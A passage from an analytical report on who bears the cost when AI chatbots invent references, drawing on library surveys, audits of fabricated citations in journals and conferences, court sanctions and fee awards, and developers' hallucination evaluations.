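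Wilson (2026), in *Using Stories from the Library Community to Build AI Policy*, reports early findings from a Library Freedom Project survey, which received 555 responses from workers in all types of libraries over three weeks in September and October 2025. Of these respondents, 85.9% were concerned about inaccuracy and hallucinations. Asked how AI affected their daily work, some mentioned patrons who asked about AI citations or books, but Wilson does not say how many did.

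The respondents' concern about hallucinations does not show how much time they lost, and they were not typical of library workers. The project's invitation, *LFP – AI in Libraries Survey* (2025), told people that the survey reflected the project's "skeptical approach toward AI adoption" and focused mostly on potential harms. It added that anyone looking for a survey about how great AI is could find one elsewhere. Macrina's remarks about defensive patrons drew on early survey results, so they are not separate evidence.

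In *When AI Answers First, What Happens to Reference Work?*, Jinio and Lastimosa studied a much smaller sample more closely. They started discussion threads on Reddit and collected 19 comments in April 2026 from people working in academic, public, science and archival libraries. They sorted what the comments described into four themes, including reference work as "verification and repair", and concluded that AI is shifting librarians' labour towards checking and correcting plausible but false information. Because the sample is small and limited to people who chose to reply, it can show what that work consists of, but not how much of it there is or whether it has displaced anything else.

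### Counting invented references in published papers

The evidence is much better for journals, because researchers can download millions of reference lists and check them by computer. Zhao and colleagues did this with papers from four collections. Three of them, arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, host preprints, which are papers that authors post before or without journal review. The fourth, PubMed Central, holds published biomedical articles, and they sampled 10% of these.

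The share of references that matched no database, which had always included some real ones, stayed fairly stable through late 2022 and then rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues attributed the rise to invented references:

> invented references ≈ all references × (unmatched share now − unmatched share before 2023)

By August 2025 the difference was 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN, which covers social science, law and the humanities. This came to about 12,700 invented references that month, nearly two-thirds of them in PubMed Central. Assuming the trend continued to December, Zhao and colleagues estimated 146,932 for all of 2025.

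The estimate depends on the rate of ordinary failures staying the same. If authors had begun to cite more obscure sources for reasons unrelated to AI, the method would count those sources as invented. This is unlikely to explain much of the rise, because both fields and individual papers whose abstracts had more signs of AI writing also had more unmatched references. The estimate could also be too low. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title, so an invented reference that enough authors had copied would have passed.

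Most of the affected papers had only a few bad references among many good ones. The share of papers with at least one bad reference rose by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the collection, while papers with mostly bad references remained rare. This makes it hard to screen papers by eye, because one false entry in a list of 50 doesn't make the list look strange.

#### How many get past the checks

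Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. They found that the share of invented references in these manuscripts had reached 2.2% by August 2025, several times the rate in accepted papers. The moderators were not auditing reference lists, so they were probably rejecting these manuscripts for other faults that tend to accompany invented references. Even so, the moderators let through 78.8% of the invented references submitted to arXiv.

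Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained. The sample includes only papers that a journal published. If an editor rejected a paper because of an invented reference, it would be missing from the sample unless another journal accepted it. The figure therefore shows that journals rarely repair the reference lists of papers they accept, but it is little help in estimating how many papers they reject.

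Joe Shockman, whose company Grounded AI sells a reference-checking tool, says editors do turn away many submissions with problem citations. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026) reports his claim that the tool flags about ten times as many problem citations in submissions as in published work. He has a commercial interest in publishers screening submissions, but his claim and the 85.3% figure can both be true.

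### Why the audits give different rates

In *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) audited almost 2.5 million open-access papers in PubMed Central, from January 2023 to February 18, 2026. They checked only the 97.1 million references (77% of the total) that carried a PubMed identifier, a number that points to a record in the main index of biomedical research. A program compared each reference with the record its number pointed to. An automatic filter and then a language model removed mismatches caused by formatting errors, such as shortened titles. Topaz and colleagues searched four databases for the remaining mismatched references, and classed a reference as fabricated only if none of the databases contained it.

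Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries without knowing how the program had classified them, and the results implied that 91% of the references it called fabricated were fabricated. They did not measure how many fabricated references the program missed.

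The check seems to have missed a great many fabricated references. At the end of 2025 the team found 51.3 per 10,000 papers, or about 0.013% of the references they checked. Zhao and colleagues found a rate of 0.27% in PubMed Central a few months earlier, roughly 20 times as high, in largely the same literature.

The most likely reason is that the audit required each reference to have a PubMed identifier, and an invented paper has none. An invented reference could enter the audit only if it had been given a different paper's identifier. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) suggested that authors seldom supply identifiers and that software at the publisher or at PubMed Central adds most of them, sometimes using the wrong paper's. If so, most invented references would have no identifier and would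 be among the 23% that Topaz and colleagues left out, which they describe as mostly websites, books and other material outside the index.

Naddaf and Quill's own investigation, for the news section of *Nature*, supports the higher estimate. Grounded AI ran its tool on more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers, and *Nature*'s journalists then checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. They found that 65 cited at least one work that did not seem to exist. That is about 1.6% of the sample, seven times Topaz and colleagues' rate for the same year, even though the journalists did not check several hundred other publications the tool had marked as carrying some risk. The sample covered all subjects, so part of the gap may come from fields outside medicine. Naddaf and Quill extrapolate that more than 110,000 of the roughly seven million publications from 2025 contain invalid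 references.

Computer science has higher rates again. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined all 17,842 papers from 2024 and 2025 at ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language processing. From 741,656 references, they selected those that mentioned one of these conferences or arXiv and checked the titles against several databases. This left 4,104 doubtful references in 2,950 papers. They then checked these papers by hand, stopping at the first invented reference in each, and found one in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). The rate was 3.7% at EMNLP, the last of the three conferences in 2025.

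The 2025 figure is about 12 times Topaz and colleagues' rate for that year. Some of the difference is real, since computer scientists took up language models early and Zhao and colleagues also found high rates in the field. Some comes from differing definitions. Topaz and colleagues counted a reference only if its title matched no publication, whereas Sakai and colleagues also counted references that resembled a real paper but had at least two important details wrong, such as the authors and the page numbers. A model produces this second kind when it has learned a real paper's details only partially.

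Deciding how strictly to judge faulty references is hard, because people make such mistakes too. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) looked at papers on computing education and counted a reference only if it contained demonstrably false details and repeated searches found no matching work. At their field's main conference, the count rose from 3 references in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers had one. They also examined 828 references whose listed authors did not seem to match the publisher's records. In 229 of these, the reference was correct in the paper and the publisher's database had garbled it. An automatic audit without a human check could easily have counted these as the writers' mistakes.

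Invented references also existed before chatbots. Gizmodo describes one, credited to Van der Geer and others, that a Middlesex University professor found in at least 400 papers in 2017. It was effectively filler text that nobody had removed. But every audit described here that compared different years found a steep rise in invented references. The Van der Geer reference was also a single fake, so checkers only had to learn it once.

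### Who does the extra work

Editors and reviewers are the first to encounter invented references. Alison Johnston, co-lead editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. She runs each paper through plagiarism software to find references that only partly match published ones, then checks the suspicious ones herself. She did none of this before 2025. The checks also make honest authors wait longer.

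Reviewers, who are usually unpaid, are poorly placed to catch false references. Sakai and colleagues point out that only someone who knows the cited work well is likely to notice a false reference, and that conferences now ask reviewers to assess many papers on unfamiliar topics in little time. Some reviewers risk having their own submissions rejected if their reviews are late. A reviewer who looked up all 40 or so references in a typical paper would have less time to assess its experiments.

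If nobody notices a suspect reference before publication, the checking falls to people who are less likely to know that anything is wrong. Waite's colleague, a psychologist, asked her for two articles cited in a paper in *Digestive Diseases and Sciences*. Waite searched for all 14 of the paper's references and found that 12 did not exist. The author told Retraction Watch that she had submitted the wrong draft, and partly blamed a brain injury. She supplied a new list of 21 sources, of which the journalists could verify four, and then a third list on which everything appeared to be real. Someone outside the paper had to check each list. Waite had also reported the problem to the publisher, Springer Nature, which opened an inquiry.

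False references can also affect the researchers they name. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse who studies fabricated papers, received an alert that a dental journal had cited him. The cited title resembled that of one of his preprints, but the reference said it was published in *Nature*, and the link did not lead to his work. He reported the error in January 2026 on PubPeer, a site for comments on published papers, and the journal corrected it in March. One of the paper's authors said that the reference was a corrupted suggestion from a language model, included by accident during drafting, and that it did not affect the paper's conclusions. Invented references may also give researchers unearned credit. Zhao and colleagues found that when the named authors were real people, they tended to be more prominent than those in genuine references.

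Retraction Watch reports that, at the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the papers that Topaz and colleagues identified. This saves publishers work, but every uncorrected reference can waste a reader's time. Review articles are a particular worry because doctors and other researchers use them to find original studies, and Topaz and colleagues found a fabrication rate 57% higher in reviews than in other papers.

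Editors disagree about what they should do. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, argued in a commentary published with the audit that a paper with a hallucinated reference should be retracted, and that this might make authors check more carefully. Topaz thinks a correction is more proportionate when only one or two references are wrong and nothing important depends on them. Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two. A correction is kinder to the author, but someone at the journal has to check that nothing important depends on the reference. Automatic retraction would require less judgement from editors and put more of the burden on the person who failed to check.

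Some journals and conferences have already moved in that direction before publication. Johnston does not accept resubmissions of such papers at her journal. The organisers of ICLR, a large machine learning conference, rejected every 2026 submission in which they confirmed a hallucinated reference. These penalties give authors a reason to check, which reduces pass-through, but they do not compensate the editor for the work of finding the problem.

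Authors may also gain from not checking their references. Zhao and colleagues found that, from the years before 2023 to 2025, the output of authors with invented references grew faster than that of comparable authors, by a factor of 1.33 in PubMed Central and 3.13 in SSRN. This fits the idea that language models let people write more papers with less care. But anyone who published a lot in 2025 also had more chances to include a false reference, so the comparison probably exaggerates the effect.

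### What checking tools save

Software can look up a reference in several databases within seconds. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked every reference by hand and found 71 sound and 33 problematic. The last column below adds correct and false warnings to give the number of references a person would still have to look up.

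| Tool | Problems caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Left to check by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 68 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 65 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 57 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 77 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 38 |

RefChecker missed almost none of the problems but saved the human checker only about a third of the work. HalluCiteChecker, which Sakai and colleagues built, saved nearly two-thirds of the work but missed almost half of the problems. The test used so few documents that the ranking could easily change. HalRef is designed for papers in the ACL conference format, which may explain its poor result. The 33 problems included wrong links and mismatched authors as well as nonexistent works, so the test was harder than checking whether each work exists.

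Most reference lists have far fewer faulty references than these three. If RefChecker made false alarms at the same rate on a list of 40 sound references, it would flag about 20, and an editor would check them all and find nothing wrong. The tools make mistakes mainly because they misread PDF files or because the databases lack the cited work. Neither problem depends on whether an author used a chatbot, so honest authors who cite regional journals or books in other languages are likely to attract more suspicion than others.

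Larger screening efforts have done better. GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, screened more than 700,000 citations in submissions to ICLR 2026 and passed 9,000 (about 1.3%) to people to check. Naddaf and Quill do not report how many invented references it missed. Nobody was going to check 700,000 citations by hand, so the alternative was no checking at all. Compared with that, GPTZero's software created work for the organisers but kept the false references it caught from reaching later readers.

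Sakai and colleagues suggest a less laborious way to use such tools. Of the papers in which their program flagged a single reference, only 5% contained an invented one. The share rose to 61% for papers with four flagged references and 100% for those with nine or more. An editor who looked only at papers with at least three flagged references would have checked 168 papers instead of 2,950 and found 96 of the 295 that contained invented references. The editor would have missed the other 199 because most of the affected papers have just one or two invented references.

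Authors can run the same tools before they submit. They know which papers they have read, so they can settle most false alarms in a few seconds, whereas an editor has to investigate each one without that knowledge. CheckIfExist is open source, and the French research agency CNRS gives its scientists a similar tool, bibCheck, that Cabanac helped to develop. Publishers are also paying for their own screening. IOP Publishing uses Grounded AI's tool on submissions to all the journals it owns, and Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it was investing in technology and specialist staff to catch problem citations. Waite's hospital library benefits somewhat from that spending, but only for papers that have not been published yet.

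## Courts and opposing parties

A judge can order someone who submits an invented reference to a court to pay for the trouble it causes, which a librarian or a journal editor cannot do. Lawyers support their arguments with precedents, earlier rulings that a court must follow or may find persuasive. The judge can fine whoever cites a precedent that does not exist, and can also order fee shifting, which makes one side pay some or all of the other side's legal costs.

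*Mata v. Avianca* (2023), an injury claim against an airline in New York, made the problem widely known. According to *AI Hallucination Cases*, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin's public database of such decisions, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six rulings that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers stood by them and supplied copies, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He wrote that "the opposing party wastes time and money in exposing the deception", but the fine went to the court, not to the airline.

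### From the filing to the sanction

Bruce Stewart, the opposing party in an Alabama family dispute, did get his money back. Justice McCool (2026) describes the work involved in unusual detail in *Laurie Ibach and Mark Stewart v. Bruce Stewart*. Stewart's niece, Laurie Ibach, and her brother had sued him over two family trusts and lost because they sued too late. Their lawyer, Perry Hall, appealed to the Alabama Supreme Court with a brief that relied on AI for its authorities, which probably saved him a good deal of time.

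Stewart's lawyers then had to look up the authorities before they could answer them. Some were easy to dismiss. A legal citation names a volume and page in a series of law reports, so a false one usually leads to an unrelated case. Hall's citation for a Nebraska ruling on trusts, for example, led to an Iowa criminal case. Other rulings were real but did not contain the words Hall had quoted, which the lawyers could establish only by searching the whole text. One of these rulings supported Stewart. His lawyers used about a dozen pages of their brief to explain this to the court, and at that stage Stewart bore the cost.

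In his reply, Hall apologised in a footnote for misquoting two articles, promised that "the mistake will not recur", and cited two nonexistent cases in the next sentence. Stewart had already filed his only brief, so the court had to check the reply on its own. About 15 pages of its published opinion cover what it found. Taxpayers fund that work, and people with other cases before the court may wait longer for a decision.

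In January 2026 the court ordered Hall to show cause, meaning to explain why he should not be punished. Hall attended the hearing with his own lawyer, admitted misusing AI, and offered to reimburse Stewart. A few days later he delivered a cheque for $17,200, the amount Stewart's lawyers estimated they had spent responding to the false authorities. In April the court formally ordered that payment and charged Hall double the court's costs for the appeal. It also dismissed the appeal, referred Hall to the state bar for possible discipline, and required another lawyer to sign anything he files with the court in future.

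Stewart therefore recovered his lawyers' whole estimate. The court also recovered some money, but the amount was based on the ordinary costs of an appeal, not on the hours its staff had lost. Justice Mendheim doubted that even this charge was lawful, because the rule on frivolous appeals lets the court award double costs to the opponent, not to itself. He also mentioned losses that the $17,200 did not cover, such as the added stress on Stewart and the work his lawyer might have done for other clients.

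Ibach and her brother lost their appeal because of Hall's conduct, although nothing suggests that they used the AI tool or approved the citations. They were bystanders too, but they had chosen Hall and may have a malpractice claim against him. Justice Sellers thought it wrong to dismiss an appeal to punish a lawyer, but he would have upheld the original ruling on its merits, so Ibach and her brother would also have lost under his approach.

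### Paying for a wasted brief

Two days before the Alabama ruling, the Oregon Court of Appeals divided the costs differently. In *Williams v. Honl*, Chief Judge Lagesen (2026) found that Carol Williams's lawyers had cited six of the nine cases in their brief for nonexistent quotations or for points the cases could not plausibly support. The cases were real, so a program that only checks whether a case exists would probably have missed these errors.

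Honl's side asked for $8,044.25, for about 23 hours of work by her lawyer and an assistant, or roughly $350 an hour. Only about 3.5 of those hours went on the show-cause order and a request by Williams's lawyers to replace their brief. Most of the rest went on writing Honl's answer to the brief. The court struck out the faulty brief and allowed Williams to file a new one, so Honl, who would have had to answer one brief anyway, now has to answer two. The award pays for the first answer. It may slightly overpay her, because some of the research will be useful again, but it includes nothing for the delay.

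The court took no money for itself. Lagesen wrote that every hour spent on false citations is taken from properly argued cases, but thought the award was large enough and the lawyer was unlikely to do it again. The court also let Williams keep her appeal because it saw no sign that she had contributed to the mistake.

### Fines and fee awards

In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, even if it wins, so an opponent who has spent time looking for invented cases usually needs a sanctions order to recover any of the cost. Even a large fine may not compensate the opponent, because the court can direct the money elsewhere. The Oregon Court of Appeals ordered the attorney Bill Ghiorso to pay $10,000 to the state's judicial department for a brief with at least 15 invented citations, as Law & Crime reports. A New York appeals court ordered another attorney and his firm to pay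 $10,500 to a fund that compensates clients of dishonest lawyers, according to Loudon (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026) describes a fine payable to a nonprofit legal service.

Deterrence does not depend on who receives the money. A lawyer who expects to lose $10,000 has the same reason to check a citation whether the money goes to the court, a charity or the other side. But for the lawyer to take full account of the harm, the expected payment has to match it, and a fine is often only loosely related to the harm. An Oregon formula, for instance, bases the fine on the number of fake citations and quotations, but one invented case among plausible ones can take longer to expose than several obvious fakes.

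Fee awards reflect the opponent's actual work more closely and can be much larger. In a bankruptcy case, the law firm Gordon Rees reimbursed more than $55,000 in legal fees to the lawyers for a hospital and its lender, days before a former Gordon Rees lawyer had to explain invented citations to the judge. Bloomberg Law's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations* describes the payment, which suggests that firms may pay early in the hope of a milder sanction. Some judges limit what the opponent can claim. In a Massachusetts insurance dispute, the judge capped the opposing side's costs at $10,000, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

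An order can also combine a fine with compensation for the other side. Mealey's *N.Y. Justice Says AI Train Has Arrived For Lawyers* (2026) reports that a New York justice fined two lawyers $1,000 each and made their firm pay the other side $8,000. The headline "$10,000 in sanctions" adds these together, though only the $8,000 compensated anyone for the extra work. The largest penalty against US lawyers so far, $110,204.38 in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon, is also a combined figure. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) puts the lead lawyer's fine at $15,500, so most of the total was presumably the defendants' legal fees.

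### What Charlotin's database shows

Charlotin, who teaches at HEC Paris, began collecting cases in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were really a problem for courts. He normally includes a decision only if it finds or implies that someone relied on material invented by AI, but he makes an exception for some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. He excludes mere accusations and fake citations that the court never discusses. The database includes warnings and orders to explain as well as punishments. It covers the United States best, because court records are easier to get there.

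Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the database had an estimated 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year. It had 1,455 by May 17, 2026, and 2,334 by late November, when Robert interviewed Charlotin for *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). He told her, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

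The number of cases per quarter has begun to fall. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He mostly credits better models and tools, which is plausible, though the evidence on older models is mixed. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of invented citations did not consistently decline, and GPT-5.1 did worse than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

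Some of the decline may also disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The four quarterly figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. That is about 230 more than the database contained at the end of 2025, so he must have found many of these cases after that. If he finds another 86 decisions from the third quarter of 2026, that quarter will match the first. The fourth quarter's count is the least complete because it covers less than eight weeks.

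#### How often anyone pays

Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database's US entries on October 12, 2026. Of 587 entries involving lawyers, 158 (27%) listed a payment of more than a dollar. The median payment among those was $3,000, and 69 were for $5,000 or more. The true share may be somewhat higher, because a court can set the amount in a later order that the entry does not yet include.

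The $3,000 median combines fines with fee awards, so it doesn't show what opponents typically receive. Even if the opponent received the whole sum, it would cover fewer than nine hours of legal work at the rate in *Williams*. Ibach's uncle and Honl received far more than $3,000, but their cases were unusually bad. An opponent who finds one fake citation in a short motion may need only an hour or two of legal work.

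Some judges think such sums are too small to change behaviour. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama (2025) wrote that reprimands and modest fines were not enough to deter misconduct. Cases have dropped since then, which could be because sanctions have started to work or because models have improved.

Most lawyers caught filing AI confabulations work in small practices. *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn's analysis of 114 US cases up to October 2025, found that 90% of the firms involved had no more than 25 lawyers, and half were solo practices. Pfefferkorn notes that such lawyers have heavy caseloads and little support. A fine of a few thousand dollars is a real cost to them, but they also have the most to gain from a tool that writes a brief in minutes.

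### People who represent themselves

Lawyers account for a minority of the US cases. Of the 1,492 entries Vaquill counted, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves. A year earlier, Pfefferkorn had found 160 such cases alongside her 114 involving lawyers, so both groups grew about fivefold.

Courts seem to treat self-represented people more leniently, though Vaquill gives no penalty figures for them. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) describes at least 13 New York cases over a year, six involving people without lawyers, and reports that judges were not imposing big fines on them. But in an early Maine case, a court dismissed a self-represented person's complaint and ordered payment of the other side's fees. The Oregon Judicial Department also lists a 2026 decision that sanctioned a self-represented party who had relied on search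 engines and AI.

Courts have good reasons to be gentler with people who have no lawyer. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) points out that these litigants lack access to commercial legal databases and often do not know that AI can invent cases. They also have no professional licence to lose. But the opponent spends just as long looking for an invented case whoever cited it, and an order to pay is worth little if the person who cited it has no money. Fee shifting is therefore weakest in cases where the person has no lawyer, which are the largest group.

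#### More filings, and more of them written by AI

Shah and Levy (2026) tried to measure how many court filings are written with AI's help. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, they ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 federal civil complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. It flagged 1% of those from 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. The detector had wrongly flagged only one of 800 complaints from before ChatGPT.

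These figures measure the use of AI, not confabulation. Complaints are unlikely to contain invented precedents because they mainly set out what happened and what the person wants. Citations matter more in the briefs that follow. The detector doesn't show whether the flagged complaints contain invented cases or whether their writers went on to cite some later.

Shah and Levy also found that self-represented people brought 16.8% of non-prisoner federal civil cases in the 2025 fiscal year, up from a steady 11% or so in earlier decades. By the second quarter of 2025, the number of documents and orders recorded in the first 180 days of these cases was 158% above its pre-AI average. The court has to deal with each of them, and the opposing party has to read many of them.

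AI is not the only possible cause of the recent increase. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that federal agencies have cut back their own enforcement, leaving people to sue for themselves. It also criticises the study's reliance on a commercial detector whose workings are secret. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts said the study does not prove that anyone sued because of AI. He noted that self-represented filings also rose nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013, around the Great Recession. But the self-represented share of cases in Shah and Levy's study stayed near 11% in those years, which suggests that cases with lawyers rose too. Shah and Levy claim only that the recent increase is hard to explain without AI, not that they have proved AI caused it.

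#### Is the help worth the burden?

Many people who cannot afford a lawyer have genuine claims, and a chatbot can help them put those claims into a form courts will accept. This could greatly benefit people whom the legal system has served badly, but the results so far are modest. According to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026), judges dismissed about 60% of self-represented cases before AI and 63% since. Settlements rose from roughly 20% to 23%, and fewer than 1% of self-represented people won in either period.

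If the number of cases brought by lawyers stayed the same, a rise in the self-represented share from 11% to 16.8% would mean about 163 self-represented cases for every 100 before. At the rates above, about 38 of them would settle instead of 20, and about 103 would end in dismissal instead of 60, which is 18 more settlements and 43 more dismissals. This estimate is rough, because AI did not cause all of the growth and some defendants settle weak claims just to avoid legal fees. It does suggest that a fair number of people can benefit even when the success rate is low.

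It is hard to say whether that gain justifies the extra work, but it does little to excuse invented precedents. A person with a good claim gains nothing by citing a case that doesn't exist, and may lose the claim because of it. Free tools can also catch many of these citations. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) recommends that anyone using AI for legal work compare the output with real court records, using tools from the nonprofit Free Law Project. People who don't know that chatbots invent cases are unlikely to look for such a tool, so it would help more if the chatbot ran the check itself.

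Heavy fines on self-represented people would probably reduce invented citations, but would also deter some people with good claims. Leniency protects those people but leaves the burden on their opponents. In Shah and Levy's data, the growth is concentrated in areas such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, where the opponent is often a lender or a public body that can afford a few extra hours of legal work. An individual who has to pay a lawyer to answer a neighbour's invented precedents is much worse off.

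### When an official cites the invented case

Nearly all of the 1,492 entries in the US database name lawyers or self-represented people. About 20 name neither, and these include cases involving experts, prosecutors and judges. The database may undercount such cases, because a judge's own mistake normally comes to light only if somebody appeals or the judge corrects it.

In November 2026, a senior prosecutor for England's Crown Prosecution Service was found to have cited an imaginary precedent in the High Court. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a *Guardian* report that traces the citation to an AI response that appeared during an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory". In such a case, the public pays for the prosecutor's and judges' time, and would also fund any costs the service had to pay the other side. Sanctions against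 a public body therefore move much of the cost from one public budget to another, unless the individual lawyer has to pay.

When a judge relies on an invented case, the losing party may have to pay for an appeal to correct a mistake that neither side made, and in most legal systems cannot sue the judge for the expense. Legal publishers also have to decide how to represent hallucinated authority in their research databases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses the choices they have made. Even a ruling that exposes a fake case usually repeats its name, as the Alabama opinion does dozens of times, so a later reader or an AI model could see the name there and mistake the case for a real one.

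### What fee shifting leaves unpaid

Opponents usually have to find the invented citations themselves to recover their costs. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for fabricated citations but refused to award legal fees to the other side. The ABA Journal reports that the opposing lawyers had not alerted the court to the fakes and apparently learned of them only from its show-cause order. The refusal makes sense if fees are meant as compensation, since those lawyers had not spent time uncovering the fakes. But courts have also begun to criticise opposing lawyers who miss fakes, and UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes checking the other side's citations as a professional obligation.

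The duty to check citations creates work even when all of them are genuine. Suppose one brief in a hundred contains an invented case, and confirming that all the cases in a brief exist takes half an hour. Opposing lawyers would spend 50 hours checking to find one bad brief, and could ask for payment only for the half hour spent on that brief and the work that followed. Their clients would pay for the other 49.5 hours. Some of this time is not new, because careful lawyers have always read the main cases cited against them, but they did not previously have to wonder whether the minor ones existed.

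A court award does not guarantee prompt payment. In February 2026 Judge Katherine Polk Failla of New York entered a default judgment against a company in a trademark dispute because its lawyer, Steven Feldman, had repeatedly filed false citations. Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026) quotes her conclusion that he "apparently cannot, learn from his mistakes". In October, in what appears to be the same case, a judge ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI. According to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, he had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect directly, so they had to spend more time going back to the judge. His client lost the case without a decision on the merits and would have to bring a separate claim against him to recover anything.

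Fee shifting reimburses the parties, so the clearest cost it leaves unpaid is the court's own time. A fine can cover some of that cost. In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), false citations forced the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit to verify every citation in the briefs, and it wrote that judges should fine lawyers to reimburse the court for such work. But the Alabama justices disagreed about whether they could charge Hall for the court's time at all, and the Oregon judges chose not to charge for theirs. Courts also do not usually keep timesheets as law firms do, so they would struggle to calculate a bill.

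All of these orders are against users or the firms they work for. The developer is not a party to the case, and for most of the US entries involving lawyers, the database does not identify the AI tool. Any opponent who wants the developer to pay has to file a separate lawsuit, as the insurer Nippon Life has done against OpenAI.

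## What is measured and what is not

The $17,200 that Perry Hall paid Bruce Stewart is one of the few figures for what a batch of confabulations cost somebody else, and it exists because lawyers bill by the hour. Calculating a total for all bystanders requires a value for each factor in the cost formula: the number of answers, the share with a confabulation about something outside the conversation, pass-through, and the cost of handling each confabulation. Developers and researchers have put most of their effort into the second factor.

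Only the companies that run the models can count the answers, using their server logs. A raw count would be too broad, because many answers, such as a rewritten email, don't mention anything a third party might have to look for.

### Errors per answer

Developers test a model's factual accuracy before release and publish the results in a system card, a long report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model. It reports that when the model had to answer factual questions from memory, it declined less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right answers but also more wrong ones. The model's net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error.

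A user may accept one more wrong answer in exchange for one more right one, but a librarian gains nothing from the right answer and may have to deal with the wrong one. A model that gives more of both can therefore keep roughly the same net score while making more work for bystanders.

Rankings can mislead in a similar way. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Claude Fable 5 came first on the AA-Omniscience Index, which balances the facts a model recalls against those it invents, but only 15th on the index's non-hallucination rate, which measures how often a model answers wrongly when it could have refused or admitted ignorance. That rate also doesn't show what share of a model's answers are false. Suppose one model gets 60 of 100 questions right and guesses wrongly on 30 of the other 40, while a second gets 20 right and guesses wrongly on 40 of the other 80. The first guesses on a larger share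 of the questions it can't answer, 75% against 50%, but the second gives ten more false answers.

A test of false premises is closer to the Soundslice case, in which users asked for a feature the service didn't have. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card of April 2026, reports an honesty rate of 80.0% for Claude Mythos Preview on questions that assume something untrue, up from 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. On a multilingual test of facts, Mythos Preview was wrong 12.1% of the time and answered "Unsure" 55.2% of the time. An "Unsure" answer may disappoint the user, but it doesn't lead anyone to look for a nonexistent book.

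These percentages do not describe ordinary use. Test designers favour hard questions because easy ones no longer separate the best models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that error rates on its main safety tests "are not representative of average production traffic", because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. Those tests concern harmful requests, but the same caution applies to tests of factual accuracy.

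Other choices make the model look better. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement of Astra gave the model's highest score at any effort setting for each evaluation, and that users who choose a different setting may get worse answers. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune that the system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

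#### Links that lead nowhere

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked web links that a bystander might receive. The links came from the answers of ten models and research agents to 100 research questions. The researchers classed a link as invented if it led nowhere and the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. Some real pages never reach the archive, so a few of the links classed as invented may once have worked.

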